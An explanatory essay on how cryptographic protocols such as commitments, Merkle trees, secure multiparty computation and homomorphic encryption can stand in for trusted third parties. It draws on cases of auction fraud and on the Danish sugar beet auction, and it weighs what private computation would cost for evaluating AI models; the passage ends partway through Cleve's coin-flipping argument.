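# Replacing trusted third parties with cryptographic protocols, and what this means for AI oversight

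## What is a trusted third party, and why would anyone want to remove it?

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder gives the auctioneer a price that the other bidders cannot see. After the deadline, the auctioneer opens the bids and names the winner. The bidders and the seller depend on the auctioneer's honesty. A dishonest auctioneer can tell a friend what the others have offered, or let the friend replace a bid after the deadline, and the losers will probably never know. The auctioneer is a trusted third party, a party outside a transaction whose failure or dishonesty would harm those who rely on it. Banks, notaries, credit agencies and auditors are also trusted third parties.

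Since the 1980s, cryptographers have designed protocols (fixed sequences of messages and calculations) that do part of the work of trusted third parties, and whose steps the participants can check for themselves. These protocols have attracted interest in artificial intelligence, where regulators, customers and rival states often have no good way to verify what a developer says about its own systems. Garfinkel (2017), in a survey of cryptographic technologies, already suggested that new verification mechanisms might help with governing AI. How much such protocols can help depends on what a trusted party does. Auctions are a useful example because economists have studied cheating auctioneers in some detail.

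### How auctioneers cheat

Russian public bodies make small purchases, such as roof repairs or food for a school kitchen, by asking firms for sealed quotations and taking the lowest. An official who leaks the bids to a favoured firm lets it wait until just before the deadline and slightly undercut the lowest rival bid. Ivanov and Nesterov (2019), in *Stealed-bid Auctions*, looked for this pattern in records from January 2014 to March 2018. They trained a classifier to tell winners from runners-up by the timing, order and margin of their bids, which should be hard if everyone is honest. Because honest winners may also have reasons to bid late, the researchers then removed the real winners, treated the runners-up as winners, and used the classifier's success on this placebo data to correct their estimate. They concluded that leaks affected about 9% of auctions with three or more bidders and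 raised prices by 1.5% overall. They had no confirmed cases to train on, so the 9% is an inference from suspicious patterns.

An auctioneer can also profit by altering bids. *Corruption in Auctions* (2021) describes a scheme for a sale in which the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. After reading the bids, the auctioneer offers to let the winner lower their bid to the second-highest in return for a fixed fraction of the saving. If the top two bids are 100 and 80 and the fraction is one half, the winner pays 80 to the seller and 10 to the auctioneer, and the seller gets 20 less than they would have.

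Opening the envelopes in public does not stop this. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter (2006), in *Corruption in Procurement Auctions*, describe a way around it: the auctioneer has each bidder bring the bid unsealed, notes the amount, watches the bidder seal it, and later destroys one envelope and substitutes a new one. Bidders may well cooperate, since any of them might be the one who profits. In New York City, an auctioneer for the School Construction Authority, whose auctions totaled about $1 billion a year, colluded with a bidder. Ingraham, in *A Test for Collusion between a Bidder and an Auctioneer in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, compared bidding before and after the scandal broke and found differences for two auctioneers, though only at the 10 percent significance level. The cheating may therefore have gone beyond the one person who was charged.

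Replacing a human auctioneer with software changes little if the software's owner is also bidding. Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025) reports that in April 2025 a US court criticised Google's "Last Look" policy, which had let Google's own advertising exchange adjust its bid after seeing the highest rival bid in an otherwise sealed auction. AdExchanger's *Google Won’t Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business* reports that Google says it ended the practice years ago.

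### Szabo's case against trusted parties

The American computer scientist and legal scholar Nick Szabo wrote the best-known argument for removing trusted third parties. In *The God Protocols* (1997), he imagined the ideal third party as a deity. Everyone sends it their private information, it works out the result correctly, and nobody learns anything beyond the result and what it implies. If Alice wants to buy and Bob wants to sell, the deity would say only whether Alice's price is above Bob's. Szabo pointed out that cryptographers had found ways for the participants to run such a calculation among themselves, so in principle people could do without any intermediary whose work amounts to following an algorithm. He acknowledged that the calculations were extremely slow, that privacy and fairness had to be traded off against robustness, and that a protocol would do only what somebody had specified.

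In his later essay, *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001), Szabo argued that trusted parties cause most of the cost and risk in a security protocol. He complained that protocol designers tend to write "assume a trusted third party" wherever the mathematics gets awkward, leaving somebody else to build that party. Code costs very little to run once it exists, but an organisation needs staff, controls and lawyers for as long as it operates. If every user has to go through the organisation, it also decides who may take part, and its breakdowns affect everyone. His main evidence came from certificate authorities, companies that vouch for the identity of websites, one of which he had helped to build. They charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the security software itself cost a few dollars. But this evidence comes mostly from one industry, and he made no wider comparison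 of costs, so "most" is best read as a practitioner's judgement.

Following Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others, Szabo also proposed replacing "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". "The bidders trust the auctioneer" sounds reassuring, while "the bidders are vulnerable to the auctioneer" describes a weakness and leads the reader to ask what the auctioneer could do to them. He admitted that the substitution does not work everywhere. For example, a person who trusts a piece of armour because others have tested it well means nearly the opposite of "I am vulnerable to it".

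Following this reasoning, the designer lists every point at which each candidate protocol depends on somebody, states what that party is and is not expected to do, and estimates the cost and risk of each dependence. The designer then chooses the protocol whose dependences are cheapest and least dangerous, even if its mathematics is slower or less elegant.

Szabo's position is milder than his title, since he accepted that every security protocol contains some assumption of this sort. He wrote in *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* that "there is no such thing as a fully trustless institution or technology." Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading an email, for example, but the sender still has to trust the recipient not to forward it. He thought a good protocol usually replaces a complicated trusted party with a much simpler one plus some mathematics. The auction protocol in Watanabe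 and Imai's *Reducing the Round Complexity of a Sealed-Bid Auction Protocol with an Off-Line TTP* is an example. Anyone can verify the winner, the auctioneer learns nothing useful about the losing bids, and the trusted party takes part only if a bidder cheats or crashes. Szabo also had hopes for remote attestation, in which hardware reports what program a server is running, though users then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

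Szabo would have left some security holes open. When two computers exchange encryption keys for the first time, an attacker between them can pose as each to the other. The designers of secure web connections added certificate authorities to prevent this, but the designers of SSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, did not. Szabo knew of no case in which an attacker had used the gap to breach an SSH user's privacy. The absence of reports is not strong evidence that nobody did it, but his advice requires only that the attack be rare in practice, because a permanent institution to guard against a rare attack may cost more than the attack itself.

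Szabo himself raised the strongest argument against his programme, which is that deciding whom to rely on takes effort, and a trustworthy third party saves all its customers that effort. He named Visa and Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, among the institutions that connect strangers in this way, and he expected most of them to last. A bidder may not gain by replacing an auction house that has a long reputation with a protocol the bidder cannot read. A protocol that anyone can check protects people only if someone competent does check it, and most users will end up relying on whoever that is.

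### Four jobs

People trust a third party to do several kinds of work, and it can do one well while failing at another. An auctioneer, for example, has to keep secrets, compute correctly, keep records, and make judgments.

*Goethe's Second-Price Auction* (Moldovanu and Tietzel, 1998) describes a trusted third party who failed to keep a secret. In 1797 Goethe offered an epic poem to the publisher Vieweg and left a sealed note of his minimum price, 1,000 talers, with his lawyer, Counsel Böttiger. If Vieweg offered less, there would be no deal. If he offered more, he would pay only the price in the note. Vieweg therefore had no reason to understate what the poem was worth to him, and Goethe would learn that value from his offer. But Böttiger wrote to Vieweg that he could not bid under 200 Friedrichs d'or, worth 1,000 talers, and Vieweg offered exactly that. Goethe got his minimum price but never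 learned what the poem was worth to Vieweg. Leaks often leave little trace and can't be undone.

Computing correctly means applying the rules to the inputs. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If only the auctioneer sees the bids, the auctioneer can invent a second-highest bid without the winner being able to tell.

The auctioneer with the spare envelope corrupts the record-keeping. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter propose an electronic logbook, with digital signatures and time stamps, in which nobody can replace a bid without leaving a trace. They add that hiring a well-paid notary does not solve the problem as long as the notary could still swap a bid unnoticed.

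Judging is a different kind of task. Many public contracts go to the bid with the best mix of quality and price, and a committee has to score the quality. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter give a typical rule in which the total score is 80% quality and 20% price, and the price score is 100 times the lowest price submitted divided by the bidder's own price. If a bribe adds five points to a firm's quality score, the firm's total rises by four points, so it can ask 25% more than the lowest price and still score as well as if it had matched that price without the bribe. A secure log doesn't help, because it would record the corrupt score accurately. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter suggest drawing evaluators at random after the bids are in and discarding extreme scores, but they believe there is no perfect remedy.

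Szabo had described the same limit in *The God Protocols*, where he wrote that a protocol cannot replace a human third party who contributes insight or knowledge that a computer cannot supply. Cryptographers have concentrated on secrets, computation and records, where people can specify the correct behavior exactly in advance.

### The shared tools

Nearly all of these protocols use a small set of tools. The most basic is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and the slightest change to the input gives an unrelated one. Under SHA-256, a common hash function with a 256-bit output, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an input from its hash unless the input is easy to guess.

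That last condition matters for bids because Russian quotations cannot exceed 500,000 rubles. If a firm published only the hash of a bid in whole rubles, anyone could hash all 500,000 possibilities within seconds and see which one matched. The firm therefore adds a long random string *r* to its bid *b* and publishes H(*b*, *r*), the hash of both. This is a commitment, a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. After the deadline the firm announces *b* and *r*, and everybody recomputes the hash. A corrupt official has nothing to leak before the deadline unless a bidder privately tells him the number, and nobody can change the bid afterwards.

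Goethe could have committed to his 1,000 talers in this way and kept the note away from Böttiger. But Böttiger was also there to make sure the number was revealed, and a commitment fixes the number without forcing anyone to open it. With only a commitment, if Vieweg had offered 1,500, Goethe might have been tempted to call that too low, refuse to reveal his number, and haggle.

A Merkle tree extends the idea to large collections. To build one from eight bids, an organizer hashes each bid, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single hash called the root. Changing any bid changes the root. To prove that the third bid belongs to the collection, the prover supplies the hash of the fourth bid, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. The checker then recomputes the root from the bid and these three hashes. Each doubling of the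 collection adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 2³⁰ entries (about 1.07 billion) needs a proof of 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

To sign a message digitally, a person uses a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that message and no other. An auctioneer might sign a timestamped receipt for each commitment, so that a firm whose bid later disappears has evidence to show a court. The signature proves only that the holder of a certain key signed. Someone still has to establish whose key it is, which is why certificate authorities were introduced.

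Szabo's *Distributing Authorities and Verifying Their Claims* combines these pieces into an audit log. A company regularly publishes signed hashes of its transactions so far, and the contents stay private until an auditor asks to see a particular entry. This prevents the company from rewriting its books later, which is how Szabo thinks most accounting fraud works. The company can still record a false transaction in the first place, because the hashes only prevent later changes.

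### Passive and active dishonesty

Cryptographers also distinguish two kinds of dishonest participant. A passively dishonest participant follows every step of the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees, and may share them with others. An actively dishonest one may break the protocol in any way, such as by altering data, sending different messages to different people, or stopping halfway. The Russian official who follows the auction's rules but passes the bids to a friend is passively dishonest, while the auctioneer who burns an envelope and substitutes another is actively dishonest. A protocol that protects against passive dishonesty may fail completely if one participant sends a single false message, and protecting against active dishonesty usually takes more computation and communication. Anyone who claims that a protocol is secure therefore has to say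 which kind of dishonesty it withstands, and from how many participants.

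## How can parties who distrust each other compute a joint result without a middleman?

In secure multiparty computation (MPC), several parties follow a protocol that computes a function of their private inputs, and they learn only the output. In an auction, the inputs are the bids and the output is the winner and the price. The standard first example comes from Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), in which two millionaires want to find out which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth.

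### The two millionaires

Suppose Alice has 5 million and Bob has 8 million, and both know that neither fortune exceeds 10 million. Alice has published a key with which anyone can encrypt a number, and only she can decrypt. Every number of the right length decrypts to something. Yao's solution then goes as follows:

1. Bob picks a large random number *x* and encrypts it with Alice's key to get *k*. Because he has 8 million, he sends her *k* − 7.
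2. Alice decrypts ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one Bob sent. The eighth of them is *k*, so her eighth result is *x*. All ten results look random to her, and she cannot tell which one Bob knows.
3. Alice divides each result by a suitable prime number and keeps the remainders. Because she has 5 million, she leaves the first five alone and adds 1 to each of the other five. She sends Bob the prime and the list.
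4. Bob looks at the eighth number. It is 1 more than the remainder of *x*, so Alice must have changed it, which means she has less than 8 million. He tells her the result.

Bob learns nothing from the other nine numbers because he doesn't know what they were before. Alice has to send remainders because Bob could re-encrypt the full numbers and see which ones no longer matched.

Yao pointed out two weaknesses. The list grows with the range of possible fortunes, so comparing these two to the nearest dollar would take ten million entries. Bob can also lie in the last step. Yao went on to prove that two parties can compute any function privately if they can write it as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates such as AND and NOT. The amount of data they exchange grows roughly in proportion to the number of gates. He also proved that they can make the chance of undetected cheating as small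 as they like, except that no protocol can stop Alice from behaving as if she had a different fortune.

### What "secure" means

*Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) lists properties that a secure protocol should have, including privacy, correct results, and a requirement that dishonest parties choose their inputs independently of the honest parties' inputs. The last is easy to forget. Under some encryption schemes, a bidder can turn a rival's encrypted bid of $100 into an encrypted bid of $101 without learning the original number, and so beat the rival by a dollar while the rival's bid stays private. Because any list might miss a problem like this, cryptographers define security by a comparison instead.

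Cryptographers first imagine an ideal world in which an incorruptible third party, like Szabo's deity, takes everyone's inputs and returns the outputs. In this world, an attacker who controls some of the participants can only choose what they submit and read what they get back.

In the real world, there is no trusted party, and the participants exchange messages directly. The attacker sees every message received by the participants it controls and, if those participants are actively dishonest, can make them send anything. The protocol is secure if, for every attacker in the real world, some attacker in the ideal world could achieve the same effect, both on what the attacker learns and on what the honest participants receive as output. Since the ideal attacker can only choose inputs and read outputs, an attacker on a secure protocol can't do anything worse.

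To prove that a protocol meets this definition, a cryptographer writes a program called a simulator. It receives only what the ideal third party would reveal to the attacker, and must use this to produce fake protocol messages that the attacker cannot distinguish from real ones. If a program can fake the messages without knowing the honest participants' secrets, the attacker can't learn those secrets from the real messages.

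As Lindell notes, this definition lets engineers design a system as if it contained an incorruptible third party and then replace that party with the protocol. Some protocols are secure only if nothing else runs at the same time, and the stronger versions are less efficient. Many also lack fairness, the guarantee that if any party receives the output, all honest parties do.

Even a perfect third party would accept false inputs, and so does MPC. If two colleagues use MPC to see who earns more, one of them can enter an absurdly high salary, follow the rest of the protocol honestly, and appear to earn more. Lindell suggests requiring inputs that carry a digital signature, perhaps from an employer, and checking the signature inside the computation. This requires more computation, and the parties then have to trust the signer.

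The output can also reveal too much. If the two colleagues compute only their average salary, each can double it and subtract their own salary to get the other's. MPC hides the calculation, but people still have to decide which results are safe to release.

### Computing on split secrets

Many MPC protocols for three or more parties use Shamir secret sharing, which splits a number into shares. Any group of shares of a chosen size reveals the number, and any smaller group reveals nothing about it.

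Suppose Alice wants to split the number 7 among three servers so that any two can recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Alice picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3*x*. She gives each server the height of the line at its own position, *x* = 1, 2 or 3. Bob splits the number 2 the same way, using the line 2 + 5*x*.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
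|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 7, from 7 + 3*x* | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Share of 2, from 2 + 5*x* | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Sum of the two shares | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Product of the two shares | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Server 1 learns nothing from its share of 10. The secret could be 7 with slope 3, 6 with slope 4, or 0 with slope 10, because each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope. A simulator can therefore give Server 1 a random number instead of the real share, and Server 1 cannot tell the difference.

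To add the secrets, each server adds its own two shares without contacting anyone. The results lie on a new line, 9 + 8*x* (mod 11), whose height at zero is the sum of the secrets, 7 + 2 = 9. Any two servers can recover that sum from their results. Servers 1 and 2 hold 6 and 3, so the line falls by 3 at each step, and one step back from 6 gives 9. Servers 2 and 3 hold 3 and 0, and two steps back from 3 also give 9.

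Multiplication is harder. If each server multiplies its two shares, the products lie on the parabola (7 + 3*x*)(2 + 5*x*). Its value at *x* = 0 is the correct answer (14, or 3 modulo 11), but determining a parabola takes three points, so two servers can no longer recover the answer. After another multiplication, recovering the answer would take more points than there are servers.

The servers therefore have to communicate to get back to a line. Each one splits its product into new shares with a new random line and sends one to each of the others. Suppose Server 1 splits its 4 into 5, 6 and 7, Server 2 splits its 2 into 8, 3 and 9, and Server 3 splits its 8 into 10, 1 and 3. Each server takes three times the share from Server 1, subtracts three times the share from Server 2, and adds the share from Server 3. These weights recover a parabola's height at zero from its heights at 1, 2 and 3.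 The servers end up with 1, 10 and 8, which lie on the line 3 + 9*x*. They now hold a proper sharing of 3, and none of them has seen it.

Addition takes almost no work, while every multiplication takes six messages among three servers. Independent multiplications can share a round of messages, but when each one depends on the result of the one before, each needs its own round. If a round takes a tenth of a second between distant servers, a chain of twenty such multiplications takes at least two seconds, however fast the computers are.

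### Garbled circuits

Two parties can avoid most of these rounds with a garbled circuit, another method that cryptographers credit to Yao. Alice and Bob first write their function as a Boolean circuit. For each wire, Alice picks two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1, and does not tell Bob which is which.

An AND gate has four possible combinations of inputs, so Alice makes a table with four rows. In each row, she encrypts the correct output string so that only someone with both matching input strings can open it. Three rows contain the output string for 0, and one contains the string for 1. She shuffles the rows, then makes a table in the same way for every other gate. Bob, who holds one string for each input wire, can open exactly one row per gate. This gives him a string for the next gate, but he can't tell whether it stands for 0 or 1. At the end, Alice tells him what the final strings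 mean.

Alice can send Bob the strings for her own inputs. For Bob's inputs, they use oblivious transfer, a protocol in which Bob picks one of two strings and Alice does not learn which. He must not get both, or he could rerun the circuit with different inputs of his own and learn more about hers.

The number of rounds stays small even for deep circuits, but Alice has to send a table for nearly every gate and garble the circuit again for each use. In the basic version, she could also cheat by garbling a different function from the one they agreed on. Snyder's overview of Yao's protocol covers later additions that protect against participants who might break the rules.

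### The Danish sugar beet auction

MPC remained mostly theoretical for about 25 years. On 14 January 2008, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues ran an auction they had built for Danish sugar beet farmers, which they believe was the first large-scale practical use of MPC (*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*).

Several thousand farmers grew beets under contract for Danisco, the only sugar beet processor in Denmark. The EU had sharply cut its support for sugar beets, and production contracts needed to move to the farmers who could use them most profitably. In the auction, each bidder stated how much they would buy or sell at every possible price. An auctioneer would then find the price at which total supply came closest to total demand.

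It was hard to decide who should see the bids, because they revealed a farmer's productivity and economic position. Danisco could have used this information when it renegotiated its contracts with the farmers, and farmers who feared this might have bid differently even if Danisco never did it. The farmers' association, DKS, could not run the auction alone either, because some of the contracts served as security for debts that farmers owed to Danisco. A consultancy would have been very expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on who at the firm could see the bids and who would be responsible for a leak.

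Danisco, DKS and the SIMAP research project, which was behind the system, therefore each ran one of three servers. A small program on each farmer's computer split the bid into encrypted shares. After the deadline, a representative of each organisation inserted a USB stick with its secret key and typed a password. The servers added up supply and demand at each of 4,000 possible prices, which each could do without communicating with the others. They then compared the two totals at the middle price, moved to the half of the range that had to contain the market-clearing price, and repeated this about 12 times.

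Comparing two shared numbers takes much more work than adding them, because the servers have to operate on each number's binary digits. An earlier method needed over 100 rounds for each comparison. Bogetoft and colleagues designed one that needed fewer than 20, or fewer than 10 with a further trick.

The auction drew 1,229 bidders and transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights. According to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, the computation took about thirty minutes. The researchers did not time the real auction themselves, but they ran tests with random bids on the same three laptops. In tests with 500 or more bidders, the servers spent more time decrypting the shares than searching for the price.

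A simpler design would have had one party collect and shuffle the encrypted bids, and a second party decrypt them without knowing whose they were. The researchers rejected it because the second party would have seen how much farmers wanted to trade at every price, which is valuable information for a monopolist.

The farmers still had to trust several parties. Any two of the three organisations could have pooled their shares and read every bid, so the farmers had to trust both DKS and SIMAP not to help Danisco do this. The protocol also protected only against servers that tried to learn the bids while still following its steps. The farmers downloaded the bidding program from the auction's own website, where a dishonest version could have copied their bids before splitting them. In a survey taken after they had bid, 78% of respondents agreed that confidentiality was important to them, but the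 researchers accepted that most farmers would not have known what MPC was. They probably trusted the system because their own association was one of the three organisations running it.

### Later uses

In 2017, the Boston Women's Workforce Council used MPC to study the gap between men's and women's pay. Companies would not hand over their raw salary data, but 114 of them were willing to enter it into a joint computation. Together they had 166,705 employees, about 16% of Greater Boston's workforce. Lindell reports that the gap was larger than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated. MPC could not verify that the companies had entered true salaries, but a company would have had little to gain from lying, since nobody else would see its figures.

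Google uses a related protocol to measure advertising. Google has a list of people who saw an advertisement, the advertiser has a list of people who bought the product, and the two parties learn only how many people are on both lists.

### What private AI costs

A hospital might want to query a language model without showing its patients' records to the provider, or a developer might want outsiders to test a model without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Both could in principle use secure multi-party computation (MPC), though running a language model takes billions of multiplications for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces.

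They could also use homomorphic encryption, in which a server calculates on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer that only the client can read. ERCIM News illustrates this by treating 2³ as an encryption of 3 and 2⁴ as an encryption of 4. Multiplying them gives 2⁷, an encryption of 7, the sum of 3 and 4. This toy version is easy to break and can only add, while a fully homomorphic scheme can also multiply. The scheme researchers usually choose for language models allows only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh the encrypted data, which is slow.

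*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters. Processing an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens took 94.5 seconds on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times don't include generating an answer.

Better engineering still helps a lot. On BERT-Base, a much smaller model, You and colleagues cut the running time of an existing encrypted method from 602 seconds on one A100 chip to 24.6 seconds. For Llama, they rebuilt another group's method from its published description because the code was not public. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, describe what they believe is the first open-source version to run the whole model on such chips.

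*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 62 systems. It uses published times for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to project times for larger ones. Without encryption, a 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token.

| System | Method | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
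|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two servers and a dealer | 23–38 seconds, excluding preparation | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA | Three servers | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, MPC with homomorphic encryption | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption, one query | 28 minutes (estimated) | 4 hours | 23 hours |

By these figures, private computation is between a thousand and a hundred thousand times slower. The MPC systems also exchange gigabytes of data per token, from 2.1 for PUMA to as much as 19 for SIGMA. NEXUS gets down to 52 seconds per token if it handles 32 queries together, which is of little use to someone waiting for one answer. Apart from designs that use only part of the model for each token, the largest model anyone had run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record dating from 2024.

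SIGMA is the fastest partly because it brings back a middleman. Its two servers compute on numbers hidden by random masks, and a dealer has to prepare the masks and matching keys in advance. A dealer who kept the masks and saw the servers' messages could read everything. Each query also needs a fresh set of keys, which takes up 255 to 419 gigabytes. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made this approach 1.24 to 1.5 times faster on smaller models and shrank the keys by 20% to 24%. It still assumes a dealer and two non-colluding servers that follow the protocol, though they may try to learn secrets from the messages they see.

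These numbers are rough. Das and colleagues could directly compare the results of only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems. Even figures for a single system vary. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee, compared with nearly fourteen in the table, perhaps because the test conditions differed. Many systems also gain speed by replacing parts of the model with approximations that are easier to compute in encrypted form. This could matter for a safety test, since the tester would be examining a slightly different model from the one the developer sells.

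Suppose an evaluator wanted to put 1,000 secret questions to a developer's secret model, with answers of 200 tokens each. At PUMA's 164 seconds per token, a single set of servers would need about 380 days, even for a small model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites benchmarks in which isolated hardware adds less than 7% to the running time, so an evaluator with limited time will probably use such hardware and have to trust the chip manufacturer.

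## How many dishonest participants can a protocol survive, and why can it not always be fair?

In the Danish sugar beet auction, the farmers' bids stayed secret as long as no two of the three organisations pooled their shares. A protocol's corruption threshold is the largest number of participants that can be dishonest without breaking its guarantee. For this auction, it was one out of three. Between 1987 and 1989, cryptographers worked out how high the threshold can be for protocols that compute any function the participants choose.

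How many dishonest participants a protocol can survive depends on what the participants assume. *How to Play any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson) assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any attacker to solve, as most encryption does. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) drops this assumption. Its protocols withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power, provided that each pair of participants has a private line. Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård independently reached nearly the same results, but their protocols have a tiny chance of failing. *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (Rabin and Ben-Or) then added a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message. *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*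 (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson) describes a weaker guarantee for groups in which most members may be dishonest.

| How many may be dishonest | Kind of dishonesty | Guarantee | Assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | Passive | Privacy and correct results | Private lines | Ben-Or and colleagues |
| Fewer than a third | Active | Privacy, correct results and fairness, with no chance of error | Private lines | Ben-Or and colleagues |
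| Fewer than half | Active | The same, with a tiny chance of error | Private lines and a broadcast channel | Rabin and Ben-Or |
| Fewer than half | Active | The same, against attackers with limited computing power | Hard mathematical problems | Goldreich and colleagues |
| Any number short of all | Active | Privacy and correct results, but no fairness | Hard mathematical problems | Goldreich and colleagues |

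### Why a half

In the earlier example, three servers multiplied two shared numbers. Their results lay on a parabola, so all three were needed to recover the answer. Asharov and Lindell (2011) explain the general pattern in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* (BGW is the 1988 protocol, named after its authors' initials). Hiding a number from any *t* servers takes a curve of degree *t*, such as a line for one server or a parabola for two. The product of two such curves has degree 2*t*, and determining it takes 2*t* + 1 points. Each server supplies one point, so the protocol needs at least 2*t* + 1 servers, and fewer than half of them can be dishonest.

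Without encryption, no method can exceed this limit. Ben-Or and colleagues give the example of two people who each hold one bit and want to learn only whether at least one of them holds a 1. If Alice holds a 1, the answer is yes whatever Bob holds, so the conversation must look the same to her whether he has a 0 or a 1. The same is true for Bob, so any given conversation must be equally likely in all three cases where the answer is yes. But each person's messages depend only on their own bit, their own random choices and what the other has said. It follows that the conversation is just as likely when both hold a 0, so neither can tell from it that the answer is no. Encryption avoids this problem because two different conversations can look alike to anyone who can't break it.

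Even with encryption, another reason dishonest participants must number fewer than half is that they may quit partway through. In the protocol of Goldreich and colleagues, the participants first split their inputs so that any majority, but no minority, can rebuild a missing input. They then prove that each message they send follows the rules. If someone quits, the others rebuild that person's input and continue on their behalf.

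When two of four participants are dishonest, the designer has to choose between privacy and a guarantee that the computation will finish. If any two participants can rebuild an input, the dishonest pair can read everyone's inputs. If rebuilding takes three, the dishonest pair can stop the computation by leaving.

### Why a third

When servers may lie about their shares, the honest ones have to find out which shares are false. In the earlier example, Alice split the number 7 using the line 7 + 3*x* modulo 11, so Servers 1, 2 and 3 hold 10, 2 and 5. If Server 3 reports 9 instead of 5, the shares from Servers 1 and 2 give the secret 7, those from Servers 2 and 3 give 10, and those from Servers 1 and 3 give 5, so nobody can tell which server lied.

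A fourth, honest server would hold 8. Three of the four points would then lie on Alice's line, and no other line would pass through more than two of them, so everyone could recover 7 and identify the liar. In general, *t* liars can invent a false curve that happens to fit the shares of *t* honest servers. That curve fits 2*t* shares, so the protocol needs 2*t* + 1 honest servers for the true curve to fit more, or 3*t* + 1 servers in all.

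Without a broadcast channel, three participants can't be sure of agreeing on what one of them said if one may be dishonest. If Alice tells Bob "yes" and Carol "no", Carol will report the "no" to Bob, and he can't tell which of them is lying. This is the Byzantine generals problem, named after a story about loyal generals who must agree on an order although some of their colleagues are traitors. Graham and Yao, in *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements*, note that no deterministic protocol solves it once a third of the participants may be faulty. For three participants and one traitor, they calculated that even the best protocol reaches agreement with a probability of only about 0.618 if the traitor is as devious and powerful as possible.

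A broadcast channel ensures that all servers agree on what each one said, but a server can still broadcast a false share. Rabin and Ben-Or therefore devised a way for servers to recognise false shares one at a time, without a vote. When Alice gives Server 3 its share *s*, she also gives it a random number *y*. She gives Server 1 two numbers, *b* and *c*, chosen so that *c* = *s* + *by* modulo a large prime. Server 1 learns nothing about the share from these numbers, because every possible *s* fits some *y*. When Server 3 later reveals *s* and *y*, Server 1 checks the equation. To pass off a different share, Server 3 would have to guess the one value of *y* that fits it, without knowing *b*. If the prime is larger than 2¹⁰⁰, the chance of success is below one in 10³⁰.

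Once the servers have thrown out the false shares, *t* + 1 correct shares are enough, and the threshold rises from a third to a half. Ben-Or and colleagues showed that the remaining chance of error is unavoidable, since no protocol can reach a third without any errors, even with a broadcast channel.

People who rely on these thresholds also rely on the proofs being right, and the proofs took a long time to check. Asharov and Lindell published the first full proof of the one-third result 23 years after it was announced. They had to construct a new multiplication step for when between a quarter and a third of the participants are dishonest, and in 2022 they corrected errors in their own proof. *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* showed that part of Rabin and Ben-Or's protocol was insecure against an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt while it runs, and offered a repaired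 version.

### Cleve's coin

If half or more of the participants may be dishonest, cryptographers usually settle for a weaker ideal world. As Moran, Naor and Segev explain in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, the ideal third party in this world gives the dishonest side its output first, then lets it decide whether the honest side receives anything. A bidder in a two-person auction could see that he had lost and stop the protocol before his rival learned that she had won.

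Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that better design can't remove this problem. He considered two people on the telephone who want to agree on a random bit. In a simple protocol by Manuel Blum, Alice commits to a bit, Bob announces a bit, and Alice opens her commitment. The result is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. But Alice knows the result before Bob does. If she wants a 1 and sees a 0, she can hang up. If Bob then tosses his own coin, he will end up with a 1 three quarters of the time.

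If Alice and Bob are betting, Bob can treat a hang-up as a loss for Alice. This doesn't help if he doesn't know which result she wants, or if someone else may have cut the line.

Adding more rounds makes the cheating less effective but never eliminates it. Suppose a protocol has *r* rounds, and in each round Alice sends a message and then Bob does. Cleve's argument, slightly simplified, goes as follows:

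1. Since either person may quit, both need a fallback at every point, which is the bit they would output if the other fell silent.
2. Before the first message, the two fallbacks are independent fair coins, so they match half the time. At the end, they always match.
3. Each message changes only the recipient's fallback. Over 2*r* messages, the chance of a match rises from 1/2 to 1, so at least one message raises it by 1/(4*r*) or more.
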